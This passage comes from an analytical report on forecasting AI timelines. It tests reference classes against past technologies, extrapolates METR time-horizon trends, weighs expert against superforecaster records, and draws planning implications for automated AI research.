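| **What happened** | **Yes** | **Yes** | **No** | **No** | **No** | **Yes** | |
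| Promoters' dates | No (miss) | – | No (hit) | No (hit) | No (hit) | – | 3, 1 |
| One-off projects | No (miss) | – | No (hit) | – | – | – | 1, 1 |
| Measured trends | – | No (miss) | Yes (miss) | – | – | – | 0, 2 |
| Public benchmarks | – | Yes (hit) | – | – | – | Yes (hit) | 2, 0 |
| Research programs | No (miss) | No (miss) | No (hit) | No (hit) | No (hit) | No (miss) | 3, 3 |
| Sudden jumps | No (miss) | No (miss) | No (hit) | No (hit) | No (hit) | No (miss) | 3, 3 |

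No class predicts both the surprises and the non-events. The promoters' class predicts the non-events well, while the benchmark class predicted two surprises but doesn't cover any of the non-events. A forecaster could combine them by expecting success when a public score is rising quickly and otherwise assuming that the promoters' date is too early. That rule correctly predicts all six cases except sequencing.

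### Software moves fast, hardware moves slowly

A simpler explanation fits all six fields: progress is faster when the product is information than when it has to work in the physical world. Genomics, protein folding and AI produced information, such as the human sequence, a predicted protein structure and a correct proof. Fusion, nanotechnology and self-driving cars required a working reactor, assembler or taxi service. Programmers can test a new idea in hours or days and copy it for almost nothing, while reactor builders may wait years for one result and a taxi company needs permits, depots and a safety record. The explanation also fits genomics after 2003, when the cost of reading DNA collapsed but treatments took decades.

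Evidence from outside the six cases gives less support to the distinction between software and physical products. Software projects are not reliably quick or cheap. The IT projects in Flyvbjerg's data ran 73 percent over budget on average, almost the same as hydroelectric dams, although fewer of them went badly wrong. Some physical products also improve quickly. Farmer and Lafond report that the price of solar panels, per watt of capacity, fell by a factor of about 2,330 between 1956 and 2013. Sequencing became cheap mainly because engineers built better machines.

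The history of AI tests more directly whether software goals usually arrive on the enthusiasts' dates, because AI is software. The table of early AI predictions includes ten forecasts from 1957 to 1970 that gave a date for a goal and have since been judged right or wrong. Only Averbakh's forecast about chess came true in time.

A defender could reply that the rule applies only to software that learns from large amounts of data on fast computers. This condition would exclude the failures of the 1960s and keep the successes of the 2020s. It may well be correct, but the defender would be adding it after seeing which forecasts failed.

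### How easily a class fits six cases

Six yes-or-no answers can form 64 patterns, so a class that answered at random would match all six with a probability of 1/64. Someone who tries several classes has several chances. With *c* random classes, the probability that at least one fits perfectly is

1 − (63/64)^*c*

If one miss is acceptable, seven patterns out of 64 will do instead of one.

| Random classes tried | At least one gets all six right | At least one gets five or more right |
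|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2% | 11% |
| 6 | 9% | 50% |
| 20 | 27% | 90% |

The combined rule about benchmarks and promoters got five of the six fields right, but six classes had been tried, and at least one would do that well by luck about half the time. The explanation based on software got all six right. That is less impressive than it looks, because people don't count the explanations they consider and drop, and someone who has read about all six fields could easily have considered twenty.

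The odds of a lucky fit are probably higher, because the protein and Olympiad results both came from deep learning at DeepMind and may amount to one case. With five independent cases, the chance that at least one random class fits them all is 17 percent for six classes and 47 percent for twenty. The answers are also less certain than the table suggests. If Chandler counts as a major city, the software explanation fits only five of the six cases.

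People don't propose reference classes at random, and a plausible mechanism is a reason to take one more seriously. But plausible mechanisms are easy to invent once the outcomes are known. The rule "goals are met on time when people can retry cheaply" also fits all six cases, but its forecast for solar panels is the opposite of the one from a rule about physical products.

Nagy and his colleagues had the same problem with a formula that combined elapsed time with total production. It fitted past costs well but forecast future costs so badly that they dropped it from the comparison.

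### Testing a class on new cases

A fair test of each reference class uses cases that nobody used to choose it. The tester writes down the membership rule and the prediction it implies, then applies both to a list of forecasts that someone else compiled before the outcomes were known. Kahn and Wiener's list of a hundred innovations from 1967 would be a good start. About 45 percent of them came true, so always predicting failure would be right only about 55 percent of the time.

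Someone other than the tester should sort the items into classes, working from the 1967 descriptions. This can't remove hindsight completely, because whoever sorts them will already know, for example, that people still don't hibernate. Having two people sort the list independently would show how much the rule leaves to their judgment. The tester should also score the goals that were achieved separately from those that weren't, because otherwise a class that always predicts failure will look better than it is.

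Twenty new cases would be far more informative than the original six. A class whose predictions were no better than coin flips would get 16 or more of them right only 0.6 percent of the time, and the chance that at least one of seven such classes would do so is about 4 percent. Roth and Tolbert argue in *Resolving the Reference Class Problem At Scale in Machine Learning* that making many statistical predictions at once reduces the reference-class problem, although no purely statistical method can solve it for a single case.

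The most useful cases for choosing between two reference classes are those on which they disagree. The promoters' record and the rule about software both imply that Helion will not keep its promise of fusion electricity from 2028, so the result will not help anyone choose between them. A software company's dated promise would help, because the promoters' record implies that it will fail while the software rule implies that it will be kept. Two recent examples, Amodei's forecast about AI writing code and Musk's forecast of an AI smarter than any human by the end of 2025, both failed, as the promoters' record implied.

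## What the record implies for AI timelines

At the end of 2026, some forecasters expected AI to take over its own research within about a year, while others put full automation in 2040 or later. They differed partly because they were forecasting different things. A high benchmark score, automated AI research, AI that can do all human work, and large effects on the economy are separate milestones, and reaching one does not guarantee the next.

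### Current forecasts

The AI Futures Project, which published *AI 2027*, defines its milestones more carefully than most. Its *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) defines a "superhuman AI researcher" as AI so good that a company would rather have it and no human researchers than have the world's best human researchers and no AI. A company could reach this milestone and still do better by keeping some of its researchers, because the definition compares AI alone with people alone. The next milestone, "top-expert-dominating AI," is AI that beats the top human experts at virtually all tasks and can automate all white-collar work.

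OpenAI has set itself an easier goal, an "automated AI researcher" that works under human supervision. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) gives March 2028 as the target. It also reports that the company met its previous target of building, by September 2026, a "research intern" able to carry out well-defined tasks that would take a skilled researcher a few days.

Patel (2026), in *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development*, expects AI to match the best human AI researchers within a couple of years. Earlier in the year, Patel would have said superintelligence was at least most of a decade away. In *AI researchers debate what we should do next*, Patel (2026) says that Ege Erdil, a researcher at Google DeepMind, expects a longer wait. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dwarkesh Patel’s November 2026 Podcast With Paul Christiano*, quotes Patel's summary of Christiano's estimate.

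| Forecaster | Date | Milestone | Forecast |
|---|---|---|---|
| Surveyed AI researchers | 2023 | Machines do every task better and more cheaply | 50% by 2047 |
| LEAP panel | About 2025 | AI assists with 18% of work hours | 2030 |
| OpenAI | September 2026 | Supervised automated AI researcher | March 2028 |
| AI Futures Project | November 2026 | Superhuman AI researcher | Likely in 2027 |
| AI Futures Project | November 2026 | Top-expert-dominating AI | 35 to 65% before 2028 |
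| Christiano | November 2026 | Superintelligence able to overthrow the government | 1 in 3 within a year |
| Patel | November 2026 | AI at least as good as the best experts in every field | By 2030 |
| Erdil | November 2026 | AI better than any human expert, after an explosion of AI-led research | 10 to 20% before 2029 |
| Erdil | November 2026 | Full automation | Median of 2040 |

The AI Futures Project and Christiano assume that nobody deliberately slows AI down, which may not hold. *AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk* (Sandle, 2026) describes a survey in which more than half of the AI researchers questioned favored slowing or stopping work on the most advanced systems. If governments or companies did so, these two forecasts would go untested, as the 1976 fusion plan did.

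### METR's trend

Several of these forecasters rely on measurements by METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* defines a model's 50 percent time horizon as the length of task, measured by how long a human expert takes, at which the model is predicted to succeed half the time. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) estimates that horizons on METR's mostly software tasks double about every 3.6 months. The best public models had reached horizons of about 27 hours.

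A work year is about 2,000 hours, which is 6.2 doublings away. The dates below are original to this report.

| Assumption | Models reach a work year |
|---|---|
| Doubling every 3.6 months from 27 hours | October 2028 |
| The same, but today's true horizon is 2.3 times shorter | February 2029 |
| Doubling takes twice as long | August 2030 |
| Doubling slows as much as fusion's triple product did in 1978 | October 2033 |

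Errors in today's horizon therefore matter much less than errors in the growth rate, which is better established. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR’s time horizon trend*, allowed for uncertainty about how long people take on each task. The doubling time changed by less than 10 percent in every variation, but a systematic error in the human times could shift the horizons by a factor of 2.3 either way. METR (2026) had estimated that correcting for such noise might cut the best models' horizons by about 30 percent, though the cut could be anywhere from zero to 60 percent.

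Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, found that tasks that take people 30 minutes are hardly more difficult for AI than tasks that take 2 minutes, so models progressed easily from one to the other. Going from 30 minutes to 5 hours was much harder than going from 3 minutes to 30, although both are tenfold increases. The early part of the trend therefore looks more impressive than it was. This problem matters less for the period since 2025, when the best models were already past the 30-minute mark.

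Ajeya Cotra's forecast shows how hard it is to judge such a trend partway through a year. In January 2026 Cotra's median forecast was a horizon of 24 hours by the end of the year. By March a new model had reached about 12 hours, and Cotra called the forecast much too conservative in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (2026). But the 12-hour estimate had a 95 percent confidence interval from 5.3 to 66 hours, and the November figure of 27 hours is close to Cotra's original median. METR had added harder tasks by then, so the two figures aren't strictly comparable.

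Even a perfect forecast of time horizons would not give a date for automated research. *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead, 2026) reports that Kokotajlo had cut the horizon at 80 percent reliability that he thought necessary for automating coding from three years to one year. By August, in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026) doubted whether any finite horizon would correspond to that milestone. They now prefer to extrapolate how much AI speeds up programmers.

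### How far to shift trust

In the 2022 forecasting tournament, AI experts gave higher probabilities than superforecasters to all four AI results that later occurred. Bayes' rule gives the amount by which this should change a reader's trust in each group:

new odds = old odds × (experts' probability ÷ superforecasters' probability)

| Outcome | Experts | Superforecasters | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
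| MATH | 21.4% | 9.3% | 2.3 |
| MMLU | 25% | 7.2% | 3.5 |
| QuALITY | 43.5% | 20.1% | 2.2 |
| Olympiad gold | 8.6% | 2.3% | 3.7 |

If the four outcomes were independent, multiplying their ratios would give odds of about 65 to 1 in favor of the experts. But if one cause produced all four, multiplying would count the same evidence four times, so a reader should use the typical ratio only once. That ratio is the fourth root of 65, or about 2.8 to 1. If the outcomes amount to two independent pieces of evidence, the odds are 2.8 squared, or about 8 to 1.

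| Trust in the experts beforehand | One piece of evidence | Two pieces | Four pieces |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 74% | 89% | 98% |
| 20% | 41% | 67% | 94% |

It is probably most accurate to count the four results as one piece of evidence, since they largely share one cause. A reader who began with equal trust in the experts and the superforecasters should now favor the experts by about three to one. Someone who began with strong confidence in the superforecasters could reasonably still favor them slightly.

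The calculation treats each group as a single forecaster and assumes that one group has the better approach to AI. It also treats each percentage as the chance of the exact outcome. For the three benchmarks, the percentages are probably the chances of scoring at least as high as the actual result, which favors whichever group expected more progress. The Olympiad result avoids this problem and gives a ratio of 3.7 on its own. The findings should not be extended to other technologies, because the superforecasters came closer on green hydrogen and carbon capture.

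Trusting the experts more than the superforecasters changes the expected date only modestly. In 2022 the superforecasters' median date for an AI that could pass four demanding tests was 2060, and the experts' was 2046. Weighting the two equally gives 2053, weighting the experts three to one gives about 2050, and trusting only the experts gives 2046. No weighting gets near Patel's 2030. To expect AI that soon, a reader needs evidence that both groups underestimated the speed of progress. There is some, because a person who gave every outcome a 50 percent chance would have beaten the experts by 31 to 1, or by 2.4 to 1 if the outcomes together count as one. But it is easy to invent such a forecaster after seeing the results.

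### What the reference classes support

The two reference classes with the best records cover different milestones. One is public benchmarks, which predicted the protein and Olympiad results. METR's time horizons belong in this class because METR gives every model the same tests and recent scores have risen sharply. This class supports a forecast that models will reach a time horizon of one work-year between 2028 and 2030, if the doubling time is between its present length and twice that. It gives no date for the other three milestones, because no comparable test measures them.

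The record of promoters' dates suggests that OpenAI will miss its March 2028 target for automated research. Todd's rule is that when a company leader says six months, it means six to 18 months. Applied to OpenAI's 18-month promise, the rule gives a range from March 2028 to March 2031. The explanation that software moves fast points to earlier dates. Most of the AI Futures Project's methods predict a superhuman researcher between early 2027 and mid-2028. But the software explanation only partly fits AI research, because researchers also need chips and data centers for their experiments.

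Full automation includes physical work, so both the promoters' record and the software explanation imply that it will come later than the enthusiasts expect, but neither gives a date. After 70 years of AI research, the formula for the class of serious research programs gives full automation a 1 to 3 percent chance by 2030 and a 4 to 11 percent chance by 2040. The formula did worse than a coin flip on the six earlier cases, so a forecaster should give it little weight.

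| Milestone | Reference class | Dates it supports |
|---|---|---|
| Software tasks of a work year | Public benchmarks | 2028 to 2030 |
| Automated AI research | Promoters' dates | 2028 to 2031 |
| Automated AI research | Software moves fast | 2027 to 2028 |
| All human work | Research programs | 10% chance by some date between 2040 and 2067 |
| Large economic effects | Past delays in deployment | Mid-2030s to mid-2060s |

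The last row uses two delays from earlier fields. Robotaxis took 11 years to go from one driverless trip to service in ten cities, and electric motors took about 40 years to spread through factories. The row adds these delays to 2025, when coding agents became a real business. Two cases are a weak basis for a forecast, and AI revenue has grown much faster than either would suggest.

### Correcting forecasts for past errors

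A reader can also keep a forecaster's date and adjust it by the size of earlier errors:

corrected date = date of forecast + (arrival ratio × forecast wait)

Lifland and Kokotajlo adjusted the *AI 2027* timeline for the pace of progress so far. The scenario had AI going from full automation of coding to superintelligence during 2027. At 65 percent of the predicted pace, that would happen between late 2027 and mid-2029. With their later figure of 75 percent, the same calculation gives August 2027 to the end of 2028.

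The next table applies ratios of 1.3 and 1.5, which correspond to those two paces, and 3, the top of Todd's range.

| Forecast | Ratio 1.3 | Ratio 1.5 | Ratio 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Superhuman AI researcher by the end of 2027 | May 2028 | July 2028 | April 2030 |
| OpenAI's automated researcher by March 2028 | August 2028 | December 2028 | March 2031 |
| Patel's AI as good as the best experts by 2030 | 2031 | 2032 | 2038 |

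These forecasts cover only a few years, so even a large correction leaves the dates fairly close. If automated research takes three times as long as forecast, it will still arrive in about 2030.

Multiplying a forecast by a past ratio of actual to predicted time fails if the ratio comes from a different kind of claim. Surveyed researchers expected AI to take about 30 years to solve a famous mathematics problem, and it apparently solved one within a few years, which gives a ratio of 0.1 or less. In 2023, researchers expected machines to be able to do every task in 24 years. Multiplying that by 0.1 would have put the milestone in 2026, when machines still couldn't do every task. The ratios known so far also overrepresent early arrivals, because a milestone has no ratio until it is reached.

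Forecasts of AI capability and forecasts of its deployment need different corrections. Of the eleven recent AI capability forecasts that were wrong, nine were too late, though three of those concerned the same Olympiad medal. Both wrong deployment forecasts were too early. A better program can improve a test score immediately, but it doesn't shorten a drug trial, train staff or rebuild a factory. It therefore makes more sense to forecast deployment by estimating the capability date and adding a delay in years than by multiplying the whole wait by a correction factor. The delay may shrink if AI can do some of the work of installing and managing AI.

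### Objections

Trends can stall, as fusion's did. Lifland and Kokotajlo themselves expect growth in computing power for training and in the number of human researchers to slow. Because the fusion trend depended on spending, forecasters should also ask how much AI's next few doublings will cost. A slowdown as severe as fusion's in 1978 would delay a work-year horizon by five years, but a complete stop, like fusion's after 1995, would make every extrapolated date useless.

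Benchmarks may also miss what matters in real work. Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, compared extrapolations of METR's time-horizon trend with data on how staff at OpenAI and Google use AI. At 80 percent reliability, the extrapolated horizon for September 2026 was 26.7 hours, which was 133 times OpenAI's internal figure (about 12 minutes) and 177 times Google's (about 9 minutes).

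Some of this gap probably comes from the extrapolation. In METR's tests two months later, the best public models reached only about 27 hours, and that was at 50 percent reliability, a much easier standard. Some of the real tasks may also have been impossible for anyone, an objection that Naam discusses. If real-work horizons doubled as fast as METR's, a 133-fold gap would mean a delay of only about two years. But Naam finds that OpenAI's internal horizon grew far more slowly between June and October, which would make the delay much longer.

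Other tests support Naam's general point. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) found that none of six models met Epoch AI's standard for its own employees. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that METR asked models to design new AI evaluations and that its staff judged none of the evaluations useful. Epoch AI found that progress had sped up mainly in programming and mathematics, where a computer can check the answer and companies can train models on the result.

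Patel replies that AI research resembles the mathematics that models are already good at. Companies mostly want to know whether a new recipe trains a better model. They can measure this, and a model can try many recipes. The argument is good for automated research but applies poorly to other jobs. In *Responding to objections to recursive self-improvement*, Patel (2026) agrees that models lack basic learning abilities that a worker needs. Benchmarks are therefore better evidence about the second milestone than about the third.

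Lewis (2026) argues in *General capability* that no scale of AI capability has equal steps, so nobody can establish that AI is "improving exponentially" or "hitting the wall." This is a reason to forecast events rather than scores, since whether a company would dismiss its researchers, for example, doesn't depend on the choice of scale.

Artificial general intelligence may also have no precedent, since no earlier technology could do the work of its own inventors. If so, neither skeptics nor enthusiasts have a base rate, and "not soon" needs as much support as "soon." Readers can still consider how forecasters have performed. In August 2026 the most bullish member of the AI Futures Project saw an even chance of a superhuman AI researcher before 2029, and by November the whole team thought 2027 likely. Forecasts that shift this much in three months should have wide margins of error in both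 directions.

The enthusiasts' best reason for short timelines is that AI could speed up AI research and make progress faster than the past trend. The main evidence is METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). According to Lifland and colleagues, METR estimated that Anthropic was making progress about twice as fast as in the past, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times, and guessed that AI caused perhaps 80 percent of the increase. Lifland and colleagues converted this into a 1.7-times speed-up from AI. Even in their most aggressive model from less than three months earlier, the chance of that was below 4 percent.

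That is a large surprise, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, so outsiders can't check it. The recent doubling time also includes any speed-up so far, so adding it again would count it twice. It is unclear whether the speed-up will become self-reinforcing. Erdil doubts that better AI could keep extracting enormous gains from a fixed supply of chips and data, and thinks the evidence is too thin for high confidence. Kokotajlo puts the chance of a self-reinforcing speed-up above 50 percent.

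### What a planner should do

Under the fast reading, research is automated in 2027 or 2028, so anything that takes more than a year to set up has to start now, including security for AI models, outside inspection of companies and agreements between governments. A planner who waits for AI to show up in employment or GDP figures will act too late, because those effects come last. The AI Futures Project wants an industry-wide pause followed by an international agreement.

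If the corrected dates of 2028 to 2031 are closer to right, there is time to prepare the same measures and tie the costly ones to warning signs. Regulators would need unredacted access to companies' research data, because the speed of internal research is one of the most important signs. If the slow reading is right and full automation comes in 2040 or later, the main danger is making commitments that are hard to reverse. Hospitals should keep training doctors, and investors should avoid debts they could repay only if automation is rapid.

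Many choices are the same however the record is read. A precaution is worth taking if it costs less than the harm it would prevent multiplied by the chance of that harm. If the danger is AI quickly taking over research, Erdil's lowest figure of 10 percent justifies spending up to a tenth of the harm prevented, and Kokotajlo's figure justifies more than half. They would disagree only about measures that cost more than Erdil's estimate justifies. A pause is apparently one such measure, since Erdil thinks it is too early for a pause.

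METR's next measurements will help a planner choose between the readings. If horizons keep doubling every 3.6 months, the best public models should pass a horizon of one work month, about 167 hours, around September 2027. If they haven't by mid-2028, the doubling time will have at least doubled, and the planner should move toward the slower dates.
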